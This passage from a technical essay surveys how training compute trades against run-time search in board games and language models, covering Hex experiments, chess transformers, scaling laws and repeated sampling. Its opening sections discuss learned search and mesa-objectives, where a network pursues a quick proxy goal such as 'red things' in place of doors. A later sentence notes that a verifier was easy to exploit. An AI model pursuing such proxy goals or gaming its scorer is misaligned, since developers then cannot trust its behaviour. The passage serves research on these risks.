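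Distillation may undo the effect. A company that spends heavily on long reasoning has a good reason to train a faster model on the results, and if that works, the search turns back into stored skill. The large gap that remained between AlphaGo Zero with and without search suggests that the conversion is incomplete. Vendrov expects that AlphaZero's network does not search, but adds that it might fail in unfamiliar positions in the same ways as a search, because it learned to imitate one. Distillation therefore weakens the link between a developer's total run-time compute and the algorithm in any one product, since a company can use a great deal of search and still sell a model that does none.

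Another objection is that search doesn't imply a goal. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure for a coherent objective, though they concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger defended the connection by arguing that the criterion a model searches by becomes "an objective of sorts", since so much selection goes into meeting it. That is true within one search, but a reasoning model looking for a proof may judge its attempts by whether each step follows, and that criterion need not govern anything it does on the next problem. For search to amount to a lasting goal, the network would have to apply the same criterion across many situations. Conversely, Demski's missile pursues a target effectively without any search.

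The criterion still matters wherever a network does search, because developers don't choose it. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. A searching network might have learned to look for doors or for red things, and both would do equally well in training. Pressure for speed makes learned search less likely, but in any search that remains, it also favours stand-ins for the real objective that are quick to compute, since working out the full consequences of each option takes longer. The paper compares this with pain. A child who cared only about having descendants would need to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers the odds of reproducing twenty years later, which takes much longer than disliking pain.

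Millidge's distinction between amortized and direct optimization gives a reason to care about search even in systems without goals. An amortized system's behaviour tends to stay close to its training examples, while a direct optimizer can depart from its earlier behaviour as far as its compute allows. With more run-time compute, it may take actions that never came up in testing.

### What each kind of evidence could show

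Exchange rates between training and run-time compute measure how much a user gains from running a system for longer, but they don't show what algorithm the system uses. In Jones's Hex experiments, the search was written into the code from the start, and a language model that improves with repeated sampling may be applying the same heuristics each time and getting different results by chance. The published scores and prices of reasoning models don't identify the algorithm either, but they do show how much run-time compute developers are willing to provide, and so whether the conditions that favour learned search exist in practice.

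Looped networks allow a sharper test, because researchers can run them for more steps than they used in training. If a network solves larger problems that way, it has learned a procedure rather than a table of answers. The procedure could still be something like filling in dead ends, so search is only one possible explanation. Distillation experiments can test whether a fast copy performs as well as its slow teacher on unfamiliar problems. If the copy does worse, it has probably stored conclusions, but if it does as well, it may have learned a compressed search or simply a better heuristic.

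Only studies of internals bear directly on whether a network meets the definition that Hubinger and colleagues use. Researchers can look inside a game-playing network for signals that stand for future moves, alter them, and see whether the chosen move changes as it would if the network were looking ahead. For a reasoning model, they can edit or delete written steps and see whether the answer changes, since the search is in the text only if the text affects the answer. To test the selection argument itself, researchers would also have to train the same kind of network on the same task under different run-time limits and compare the internals, because finding search in one network doesn't show that run-time compute caused it.

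## Exchange rates measured in board games

Jones trained roughly 200 networks to play Hex and found that ten times the training compute replaces about 15 times the compute during play. Hex suits this kind of experiment because its difficulty grows steadily with board size, and Jones used every size from 3×3 to 9×9. The program MoHex plays perfectly on all of these boards, so he could also measure how far each network fell short of perfect play.

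The networks ranged from one layer of a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. They learned through an AlphaZero-style loop, searching a tree of 64 positions, or nodes, before each move. Jones saved 2,800 copies at intervals during training, and on each board every copy played every other copy 1,024 times. The training runs took about 500 hours on gaming graphics cards. In 9×9 Hex, a network with about 500,000 weights was enough for perfect play.

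### Elo ratings

The Elo system turns the results of many games into one number per player. If players A and B have ratings *r*, the expected score of A, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_B - r_A)/400}} = \frac{\gamma_A}{\gamma_A + \gamma_B}, \qquad \gamma = 10^{r/400}$$

The quantity γ is a player's strength. A lead of 400 points means ten times the strength, or ten wins for every loss, and a lead of 500 points means winning about 95 percent of games. Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change them. Jones set perfect play at zero, which gives weaker players negative ratings.

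Rating each player with a single number works only if strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this rule. To check that non-transitive strength hadn't distorted his results, Jones also rated every network by 64,000 games against one top network. These ratings were noisier but followed the same pattern.

On every board, the rating of the best network for a given amount of training compute started at random play, rose in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of compute, and levelled off at perfect play. Along the straight part, ten times the training compute added about 500 points. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so 9×9 needed more than 100,000 times as much as 3×3.

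At 500 Elo points per factor of ten, a network with twice the training compute of its opponent wins about 70 percent of games. Jones rounds this to two-thirds and notes that the result would be the same in a simple game where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. He treats the resemblance as a coincidence unless other games show it too.

### The trade in Hex

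To measure the effect of compute during play, Jones took networks trained on the 9×9 board and varied their search from 1 to 512 nodes. With one node, the program evaluates only the current position and plays what the network suggests. Each network's rating rose along an S-shaped curve as the search grew. Jones derived the 15-fold exchange rate by comparing combinations of training and run-time compute that reached the same rating.

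If a network needs 512 nodes to reach some rating, then at Jones's rate a network of the same size with ten times the training would need about 34 nodes, and one with a hundred times the training would need two or three. Training beyond that can't reduce the search much further, because a search needs at least one node.

Jones measured a rate of about 15 for each tenfold increase in training compute, so a hundredfold increase replaces about 225 times the compute during play. Replacing a thousandfold would need a rate of about 32. Villalobos and Atkinson give a general range of 100 to 1,000 times for saving about a hundredfold in training, but that is a judgement about several techniques on tasks with sequential reasoning. Jones's measurement falls toward the lower end of that range.

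Villalobos and Atkinson also extended Jones's Hex data and fitted a formula to part of it:

$$\text{Elo} = E + \sigma_C(\log C) + \sigma_M(\log M)$$

Here *C* is training compute, *M* is the number of search nodes, and each σ is an S-shaped curve with its own parameters. They used only networks whose size followed one fixed rule, which separates the effect of search from that of network size. They chose the smoothly broken power law from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) for the curves. It joins straight segments on a logarithmic chart with smooth bends.

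The formula shows why an exchange rate can change. A small increase in log *C* adds σ′_C points for each unit, and a small cut in log *M* removes σ′_M points for each unit, so the rating stays the same if

$$\frac{-\,d\log M}{d\log C} = \frac{\sigma'_C}{\sigma'_M}$$

Where both curves are straight, this ratio is constant, so Jones's single number describes the trade well. Near the top of either curve, its slope changes, and so does the exchange rate.

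Villalobos and Atkinson found that for weak players, a tenfold increase in training compute replaced a little more than 1.6 orders of magnitude of search compute, or about a 40-fold increase. For strong players, it took 1.6 orders of magnitude of training to replace only 1.1 of search, so each tenfold increase in training replaced about a fivefold increase in search. By Erdil's rule, training's share of the minimum total compute would fall from about 62 percent to 41 percent as the target rating rises. Training replaced less search for strong players because larger networks alone stopped improving about 500 points short of perfect play, and only more search took them further.

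At perfect play, the trade disappeared, and one combination of training and search used the least of both kinds of compute. Part of that result may come from the formula. A sum of two S-shaped curves reaches its maximum only when both curves do, so neither kind of compute can make up for the other there. If the formula had cut the sum off at zero, a better network could have replaced some search even in perfect play. The good fit doesn't rule out this explanation, since Caballero and colleagues point out that a curve of this kind can match any smooth curve if it has enough segments. The evidence that doesn't depend on the formula is that the larger networks stopped improving, though Jones's largest networks were still small.

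### Other board games

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, measured how strength grows with training compute in Connect Four and in Pentago, where players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They found that strength γ was proportional to training compute raised to the power 0.55 in both games. They calculated an exponent of about 1.3 for Jones's Hex data. Ten times the training compute added about 220 Elo points in Connect Four and Pentago and 520 in Hex. A network with twice the training compute of its opponent would win 59 percent of games in Connect Four, compared with two-thirds in Jones's random-number game.

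Neumann and Gros don't know why the powers differ. The games are different, and Jones's networks grew in both depth and width while theirs grew only in width. They also left most training settings at their default values, and better settings might change the result.

The difference matters for the exchange rate. In Jones's results, ten times the training added 500 points or cut the search needed by a factor of 15, which implies that ten times the search added about 425 points. If search added as much in Connect Four, ten times the training would replace only about 3.3 times the search. Neumann and Gros didn't measure this rate, because their main experiments always used 300 simulations per move.

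Neumann and Gros trained networks of different sizes until they stopped improving, then compared them using the same compute per move. With equal compute, larger networks ran fewer simulations, and the smallest ran up to a hundred times as many as the largest. Larger networks still won, up to a size that grew with the compute allowed per move. Beyond that size, the loss of simulations outweighed the benefit of a larger network. Run-time compute in a game can therefore be used to judge each position better or to examine more positions, and the best use combines the two.

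If the trend from Connect Four and Pentago held for Go and chess, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero could have played better for the same training time with networks up to a hundred times larger. Neumann and Gros suggest that a small network may still be the right choice when a program has a time limit, because it can examine more positions. This may explain why DeepMind trained small networks for so long, which would be a case of overtraining. But the factor of a hundred is a weak estimate, because the trend comes from much simpler games and a different type of network.

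More training compute doesn't always help. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained networks of many sizes on Checkers and Oware, a game in which players capture seeds. Playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Oware networks trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so the peak was below perfect play.

The proposed cause is the way these games end. Both players lose pieces until one has none left, so games that began differently often finish in the same few positions, which therefore appear very often in training. In Oware, larger networks predicted results from late positions better than smaller networks did, but they predicted results from openings worse, and the largest network first learned the openings and then partly forgot them. Search handles the late positions easily because few moves remain. The large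 networks had used their capacity to learn what a few simulations could have found, at the expense of openings, where search is hardest. Past the size at which this happens, a developer who used more compute on a larger network would need more search to reach the same rating.

### Playing without search code

A program that evaluates only one node per move depends entirely on what training put into its weights. AlphaGo Zero was 2,130 Elo points weaker in this setting than with five-second searches. If those searches ran as fast as the ones in training, each contained about 20,000 simulations, so search added an average of about 500 points for each tenfold increase in simulations.

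Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to put as much of a chess engine's search as possible into a network. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had the engine Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. The 15.3 billion estimates amounted to 8,864 days of search on a single processor. Stockfish needs about 1.5 seconds to score all the moves in one position this way, so it could choose about 500 million moves in play with the same amount of search.

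A transformer, the type of network used in language models, then learned to predict the estimates. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. Ruoss and colleagues compared it in a tournament with AlphaZero, Stockfish, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method.

| Program | Work per move | Tournament Elo | Chess puzzles solved |
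| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer, 270 million weights | about 30 passes | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, move probabilities only | 1 pass | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value estimates only | about 30 passes | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero with search | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, move probabilities only | 1 pass | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value estimates only | about 30 passes | 2418 | 95.9% |
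| Leela with search | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, the transformer's teacher | about 1.5 seconds of search | 2711 | 99.8% |

The transformer came within 171 points of AlphaZero with search. Most of the positions it faced were new to it, so it can't have memorised the answers, but it was still 412 points behind its teacher. Going from 9 million weights to 270 million added 274 points, or about 185 for each factor of ten. At that rate, the network would need roughly 170 times more weights to match its teacher, and Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger networks would ever close the gap.

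The transformer described as playing "without search" still compares options one move deep, since it scores about 30 moves and chooses the best. It also uses nearly as many weights per move as AlphaZero. Its 30 passes through 270 million weights come to about 8 billion, while AlphaZero's 400 passes through 27.6 million come to 11 billion. The comparison is crude, since the two types of network do different amounts of arithmetic per weight, but it suggests that much of the transformer's strength came from a larger network at run time as well as from more training. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that their program is too slow to do well in engine tournaments with a time limit.

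In clearly won positions, the transformer often rated several moves as near-certain wins and kept making such moves without finishing the game. When its top five moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99 percent, the program used Stockfish to choose among them. The ratings therefore slightly overstate what the weights alone can do.

Against people on Lichess, the transformer reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, but against other programs on the site it reached only 2299. One possible reason is that people tend to resign in lost positions. Another is that programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

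How the transformer picks its moves is a separate question. Among versions with equal numbers of weights, those with 16 layers solved the most puzzles, 81.3 percent, and doubling the layers to 32 didn't help. Some extra depth would help a network that looks several moves ahead, but it would also help one that combines many heuristics, so the result can't decide between them. (Researchers have found some look-ahead inside a chess-playing network.)

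### Language models that search

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) tested search both outside a language model and within its output. They trained a model with 2.7 billion weights only on text descriptions of chess, Connect Four, Hex and Chess960, a form of chess with shuffled starting positions. In a single answer, the model can work out the board after a move, list the legal moves with a value for each, and name the best one.

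In the external version, hand-written code ran a tree search much like AlphaZero's and called the model once for each simulation. The model also tracked the position during the search, so the code didn't need a game engine to supply the rules, except in Hex, where the model had too little training in tracking positions. When the model's answer broke the expected format, the code dropped that branch.

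| Simulations per move | Chess | Chess960 | Connect Four | Hex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1367 | 1278 | 98 | 713 |
| 100 | 1435 | 1377 | 342 | 884 |
| 250 | 1542 | 1432 | 428 | 1002 |
| 500 | 1592 | 1506 | 445 | 1048 |
| 1,000 | 1633 | 1561 | 499 | not tested |
| 2,000 | 1707 | 1602 | not tested | not tested |

Zero in each column is the rating of a plain tree search with 100 random games per move, so ratings can't be compared across columns. The gains from the first 100 simulations in Connect Four and Hex are also a little too large, because Schultz and colleagues used a cruder method to read the model's values without search in those games. In chess, that method lowered the rating by about 50 points.

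In chess, the first 100 simulations added only 68 points, while the next 20-fold increase added 272, or about 210 for each factor of ten. The first gain was probably small because the model already scores every legal move in a single call. A smaller version of the model, with 1 billion weights and less training data, took about a quarter of the training compute and was 58 points weaker. If search helps both models equally, the smaller one needs most of 100 simulations to match the larger one without search, but only about 200 to match it at 100 simulations. Two models are too few to establish an exchange rate, but the example shows how strongly the rate can depend on how much search a program already uses.

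Schultz and colleagues also estimated ratings on the scale of computer chess engines, where the version with 2,000 simulations reached 3209. They warn that the figure is inaccurate because the engines' ratings come from fast games, which the language model is too slow to play.

For the internal version, Schultz and colleagues wrote out search trees as text and trained the model on them. A prompt sets how many moves to consider at each step and how many steps to look ahead. In one answer, the model writes the tree, evaluates the final positions, carries the values back and chooses a move. It built a tree of the requested shape in 99.6 percent of 5,980 sampled positions. Its chess rating rose with the length of the text. In one position it first preferred a losing or drawing move, then looked one step further along its three best lines and switched to the only winning move.

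The model learned to search from many example search trees. Engineers chose the search procedure and used Stockfish to evaluate the positions in those trees, so the result provides little evidence about whether a model would learn to search without such examples.

### What games leave out

A game program can work out the exact result of each move with almost no compute, so nearly all the run-time compute in Jones's experiment went into judging positions. Outside games, a system often has to predict the result of an action, and errors build up with each step. Schultz and colleagues' model gave the right new position 99.6 percent of the time, even on random boards that never occur in real play, so it would get a line of ten moves right about 96 percent of the time. At 90 percent accuracy per step, only about a third of such lines would be right. A deeper search then uses more and more of its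 compute on situations that could never arise.

Games also have a definite result, which gives the search something to maximise. Schultz and colleagues leave open how to build a comparable value estimate for ordinary conversation. Villalobos and Atkinson could see the trade shrink near perfect play because they could use MoHex to identify perfect play. For a task such as writing a research plan, nobody knows how close a system is to the best possible answer, so nobody can tell which part of the curve it is on.

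Training in these games is also mostly search, as it was for AlphaZero, so the Hex exchange rate compares search done in advance with search done during play. Before reinforcement learning, most of a language model's training compute goes to predicting text that people wrote, without search. Ten times more of this training may replace a quite different amount of run-time compute than it does in Hex.

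## Exchange rates measured in language models sampled many times

Before 2022, laboratories improved their language models mainly by adding weights, as *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) explains. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's Gopher, but with 70 billion weights instead of 280 billion and four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, about 7 points above Gopher. Because it had a quarter of the weights, it also needed only a quarter of the inference compute per token.

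### The Chinchilla rule

Chinchilla's proportions came from more than 400 smaller models, with between 70 million and 16 billion weights. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues describe how Hoffmann's group used them to find the best model size for each training budget. The group trained models of fixed sizes on different amounts of data, and also varied the size while holding training compute fixed. Finally, they fitted a formula to the results:

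$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

*L* is the loss, which falls as the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. The other two terms are the loss added by having only *N* weights and *D* training tokens. The published fit has *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *a* = 0.34, *B* = 410.7 and *b* = 0.28. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94.

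Training compute is about 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens, so on a fixed budget more weights mean fewer tokens. Hoffmann's group concluded that a model with twice the weights should get twice the data. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per weight, which developers adopted as a rule of thumb. GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on only one or two, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

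The best ratio is less certain than the rule suggests. With the published coefficients, the formula predicts the lowest loss for Chinchilla's training compute at about 33 billion weights and 3 trillion tokens, or more than 90 tokens per weight. That loss is only 0.007 lower than Chinchilla's, so a developer can train at a ratio far from the optimum with almost no increase in loss. Sardana and colleagues report that Besiroglu's group found rounding in the coefficients that biases the formula's predictions, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

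A more important limit is that the rule minimises loss for a given amount of training compute, regardless of how many questions the model will answer.

### Adding the cost of requests

Sardana and colleagues instead fix the loss and minimise total compute, which is

$$6ND + 2NS$$

*S* is the number of tokens that the model will process for users over its lifetime, counting both their prompts and its answers. One percent more weights raises both terms by one percent, while one percent more training data raises only the first. Setting the derivatives equal along a line of constant loss gives the condition for the cheapest model:

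$$\frac{a\,A/N^{a}}{b\,B/D^{b}} = 1 + \frac{S}{3D}$$

The left side is how much a small percentage increase in weights lowers the loss, divided by how much the same percentage increase in data lowers it. If nobody uses the model, the right side is 1 and the condition reduces to Chinchilla's. If users send and receive three times as many tokens as the model trained on, the right side is 2, so an increase in weights must lower the loss twice as much as the same percentage increase in data to be worth making. The model that needs the least total compute is then smaller than Chinchilla's and trains for longer.

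Sardana and colleagues solved the problem numerically because no simple formula gives *N* and *D* when *S* is above zero. To match the quality of a 7-billion-weight Chinchilla-style model over 100 billion tokens of use, the best choice is only slightly different, with 6 billion weights and 1.18 times the data. To match a 30-billion-weight model over 10 trillion tokens, it is 13.6 billion weights and 2.84 times the data. This second choice raises training compute by 29 percent but cuts inference compute by 55 percent and total compute by 28 percent.

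The calculation assumes that demand depends only on the model's quality. Sardana and colleagues point out that a smaller model answers faster and may therefore attract more use, which would strengthen the case for it.

FLOP counts also understate the money saved. Sardana and colleagues assume that chips reach about 50 percent of their peak speed in training but only 1 percent when generating text, because of the memory limits that Erdil mentions. With 2 trillion tokens of use, a 70-billion-weight Chinchilla-style model needs only 1.3 percent more FLOP than the model of equal quality that needs the least, but it costs 36 percent more than the cheapest one.

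### Ten attempts for the price of one

Every request gets one answer in that calculation, but a developer can also use inference compute to make several attempts at the same question. If each attempt is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A forward pass takes about 2*N* FLOP, or 140 billion for a model with 70 billion weights and 14 billion for one with 7 billion. If their answers are the same length, one attempt by the larger model uses as much compute as ten by the smaller one. Suppose the larger model solves a question 60 percent of the time. The table shows how the smaller model does on a question it solves in 20 percent of attempts and on one it solves in 1 percent.

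| Attempts by the smaller model | Compute, relative to one answer from the larger model | pass@*k* if *p* = 20% | pass@*k* if *p* = 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 20% | 1% |
| 10 | 1 | 89% | 10% |
| 100 | 10 | over 99.9% | 63% |

If the smaller model succeeds in 20 percent of its attempts, it overtakes the larger model after five attempts, using half the compute. If it succeeds in 1 percent, it needs 92 attempts and about nine times the compute. The two models perform equally well at equal compute when the smaller one succeeds in about 9 percent of its attempts. The compute needed to replace a larger model by sampling therefore depends heavily on how hard the question is for the smaller one.

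An average success rate can hide differences between questions that limit the gain from repeated sampling. Suppose a model solves half of a test's questions, each in 40 percent of attempts, and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is 20 percent. If one correct answer in ten attempts counts as a success, it scores about 50 percent, compared with 89 percent if every question had a 20 percent success rate.

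### What extra attempts replaced in earlier models

Villalobos and Atkinson compared repeated sampling with other techniques in 2023. For each technique, the table gives the largest ranges of training compute and inference compute that could be traded against each other. The last column converts the two ranges into an average exchange rate.

| Technique | Range in training compute | Range in inference compute | Inference compute that replaces ten times the training compute |
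| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overtraining | 1.2 OOM | 0.7 OOM | 4 times |
| Pruning | about 1 OOM | about 1 OOM | 10 times |
| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | 3 OOM | 6 OOM | 100 times |
| Repeated sampling, answers costly to check | 1 OOM | 1.45 OOM | 28 times |

Overtraining and pruning use more training compute to save inference compute, while repeated sampling does the reverse. The pruning method in the table trains a network, removes the smallest 20 percent of its weights, resets the rest to their starting values and trains again. Repeating this until a tenth of the weights remain takes about 4.5 times the original training compute. The pruning data came from image networks, and Villalobos and Atkinson doubt that the pattern holds for language models.

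The sampling rows are based on AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming contests. Only pass@*k* matters when a program can test every attempt. If checking takes a lot of resources, the system has to pick a few attempts to submit (ten for AlphaCode), and its score levels off once the filter that picks them stops finding better ones.

Two studies from 2024 measured the trade on language models that newer ones have since overtaken. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) gave Google's PaLM 2-S* extra inference compute and compared it with a model that had about 14 times as many weights, using 500 high-school competition problems from the MATH dataset. They trained one version of the smaller model to revise its own answers. For another version, they trained a verifier, a model that scores each step of a solution, and used it to choose among attempts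 or to guide a search.

To make the comparison fair, they gave both sides the same total FLOP. If *X* is the training compute of the smaller model and *Y* its total inference compute with single answers, a model with *M* times the weights uses *M*(*X* + *Y*). The smaller model can match that by multiplying its inference compute by

$$M + \frac{3(M-1)}{R}$$

where *R* is the ratio of inference tokens to training tokens. For *M* = 14, the smaller model gets about 258 times its usual compute per question when *R* is 0.16, 63 times when *R* is 0.79, and only 16 times when *R* is 22. With heavy use, the larger model's training costs little per question, so the smaller model gets a much smaller allowance.

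The smaller model usually did better on easy and medium questions, or with light use. On the hardest questions, extra inference compute helped very little, and the larger model did better, as it often did with heavy use. The smaller model's success rate on hard questions was too close to zero for repeated sampling to raise pass@*k* much.

Snell and colleagues also found that the best way to use compute depends on a question's difficulty. Easy questions gained most from revising one answer repeatedly, and hard ones from a mixture of separate attempts and revisions. Choosing the method by difficulty matched plain sampling with up to four times less compute (64 attempts instead of 256). But they estimated difficulty from 2,048 attempts at each question, eight times the 256 above, and did not count that compute.

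Two choices in this comparison favour the smaller model. The larger model gave a single answer, with no extra inference compute. Snell and colleagues also treated it as having trained on the same amount of data as the smaller model, although by Chinchilla's rule that is a poor way to use 14 times the training compute. On the other hand, they used early methods for revising and checking answers, and expected better ones to make inference compute more useful.

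Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, studied plain repeated sampling with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. They measured coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, which is pass@*k* averaged over a test. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 percent of issues with one attempt per issue and 56 percent with 250. The best single-attempt system of the time fixed 43 percent.

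Sampling could also save money. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model cost 3.6 cents per issue and solved 29.6 percent, while one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost 17 cents and solved 26.7 percent.

At equal inference FLOP, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter version on two sets of mathematics word problems, and on formal proofs over most or all of the FLOP range. The larger version was almost always better on competitive programming problems. The comparison leaves out training compute, which gives the smaller version a further advantage because it needed less.

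Brown and colleagues also found that when they plotted coverage against the logarithm of the number of attempts, models of the same family traced curves of similar shape, shifted sideways. A better model in the family was therefore worth a roughly fixed multiple of attempts at any level of coverage, much as ten times the training compute in Hex was worth about 15 times the search. The pattern has limits, since no model in the older Pythia family, which had probably seen little code in training, solved any competitive programming problem in 10,000 attempts.

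### Choosing a model to sample from

Both 2024 studies took the trained models as given. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, asked which model a developer should train when each question will get many attempts. They call their answer Train-to-Test scaling laws. A developer has a training budget and an inference budget per token served, and chooses the weights *N*, the training tokens *D* and the number of attempts *k*:

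$$6ND \le C_{\text{train}}, \qquad 2Nk \le C_{\text{inf}}$$

Their first method adds one term to the Chinchilla formula:

$$L(N, D, k) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + \frac{G}{k^{\gamma}}$$

Here *L* is the average of −log pass@*k* over the questions in a task, so it falls as the chance of at least one correct attempt rises. *G* and γ are fitted constants that set how much extra attempts help. Using the whole inference budget gives *k* = *C*<sub>inf</sub>/2*N* attempts, so the last term becomes *G*(2*N*/*C*<sub>inf</sub>)^γ, which grows with *N*. A larger model is therefore trained on less data and also gets fewer attempts per question, and both effects reduce the best number of weights.

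In this formula, going from one attempt to ten lowers *L* by the same amount for weak and strong models. The second method drops that assumption. It uses the Chinchilla loss to predict the distribution of success rates across a task's questions, then averages pass@*k* over that distribution. This avoids the error in the example above, where calculating from the average success rate gave 89 percent but the real score was 50 percent.

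Roberts and colleagues fitted both methods to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million weights, trained on web text with between 50 million and 120 billion tokens. They took 85 of these from an earlier scaling study and trained 21 heavily overtrained ones themselves. The eight test tasks had to be simple enough for such small models. For each task, the table shows the best overtrained model and the best Chinchilla-style model, with 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for training and 2 × 10⁹ FLOP per token for inference.

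| Task | Overtrained: pass@*k* (weights) | Chinchilla-style: pass@*k* (weights) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 49.9% (37 million) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| OpenBookQA (science and common knowledge) | 1.4% (37 million) | 0.3% (901 million) |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 1.2% (37 million) | 0.22% (611 million) |
| ARC-Easy (elementary science) | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |
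| Simple facts | 14.6% (84 million) | 5.8% (901 million) |
| Arithmetic in steps | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
| Everyday causes | 8.1% (37 million) | 1.4% (901 million) |
| Spatial reasoning | 6.0% (37 million) | 1.1% (901 million) |

Under the budget formulas, a model with 37 million weights can be trained on about 115 billion tokens, or some 3,100 per weight, and can make 27 attempts at inference. A model with 901 million weights can be trained on only 4.7 billion tokens, or about five per weight, and can make one attempt.

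The overtrained models won on every task, but their margins may be overstated. In five of the eight tasks, the Chinchilla-style model was the largest in the collection, trained on only five tokens per weight. Under the rule of 20 tokens per weight, it would have had about 460 million weights and two attempts. On LAMBADA, where the comparison did use a model of that size, the overtrained model scored 1.8 times as high, compared with three to six times on most of the other tasks.

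A developer who follows Chinchilla's rule and then samples the model repeatedly can get worse results from a larger training budget, because the rule makes the model larger and a fixed inference budget then allows fewer attempts. Under the Train-to-Test laws, results improved steadily with training compute.

Roberts and colleagues also fine-tuned all the models on three of the tasks, training them a little more on example questions and answers. The overtrained models still did better, though in one version of the fine-tuning their lead on SciQ shrank to 9.2 percentage points (66.8 percent against 57.6). The best amount of overtraining fell somewhat, which fits an earlier finding that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

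To test the laws, Roberts and colleagues fitted them to the 85 ordinary models and predicted the results of the 21 overtrained ones. The loss-based method was off by 2.8 percent on average and the accuracy-based one by 8.4 percent, and both predicted somewhat better performance than the models reached. Sardana's group had found a similar bias at high ratios of data to weights. None of the versions of the Chinchilla formula they fitted matched the longest runs of their smallest model, which had 150 million weights.

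These gaps matter because Roberts and colleagues extend their curves to training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 400,000 times the largest run in their collection. At that scale they recommend extreme overtraining for a developer whose inference budget equals one pass of a 70-billion-weight model. Developers already overtrain for other reasons. Google's Gemma 2, for example, has a version with 9 billion weights that trained on 8 trillion tokens, or about 889 tokens per weight, which is about 44 times the recommended 20. (Roberts and colleagues mistakenly give 889 as the multiple.) However, no model in the experiments by Roberts and colleagues had even a billion weights, and the tasks were far easier than those for which developers use long inference.

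The laws also treat the two budgets as fixed and separate. A developer can use them to choose which model to train for given budgets, but not to decide how much compute to move from one budget to the other, so they give no exchange rate like the one Jones measured in Hex.

### Recognising a correct answer

Results measured with pass@*k* hold in practice only if someone or something can pick out the correct attempt. Brown and colleagues tested how much this matters, using the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 on MATH problems. Coverage rose from 82.9 percent with 100 attempts to 98.4 percent with 10,000. They also chose a single final answer by majority voting, with a separate model that scores answers, and by a vote weighted by those scores. The largest gain among these methods over the same range was from 40.5 to 41.4 percent, and all three levelled off at around 100 attempts.

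Extra attempts are most valuable on problems where correct answers are rare, but voting fails on these problems because a rare answer can't win a vote. A scoring model also has trouble with them, because even a small error rate can produce more wrong acceptances than right ones. Suppose a scoring model accepts every correct answer and 1 percent of wrong ones. If 20 percent of attempts are correct, an accepted answer is correct 96 percent of the time. If one attempt in a thousand is correct, the model accepts about ten wrong answers for every right one, and an accepted answer is correct only 9 percent of the time. A proof checker accepts practically no wrong proofs, so the user could trust a proof found in the same thousand attempts.

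A larger search also has more chances to find a wrong answer that the verifier scores highly. Snell and colleagues first trained their verifier on a public set of human judgements and found it easy to exploit, even by keeping the highest-scoring of several attempts. They had to train a new one on their own model's attempts.

There is some reason to expect better checkers. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions that reached the correct answer to grade-school problems, and the reasoning was correct in more than 90 percent of them. The correct answers were mostly not lucky guesses, so a checker could use the reasoning to help identify them.

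Software is easier to check than answers to mathematics word problems but harder to check than formal proofs, because its tests are automatic but imperfect. Of 122 competitive programming problems that Brown and colleagues examined, 35 had tests that rejected solutions known to be correct. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3 percent of issues had tests that could pass or fail the same solution on different runs. On these issues, more samples give more chances to pass by luck, although the overall results changed little when Brown and colleagues removed them.

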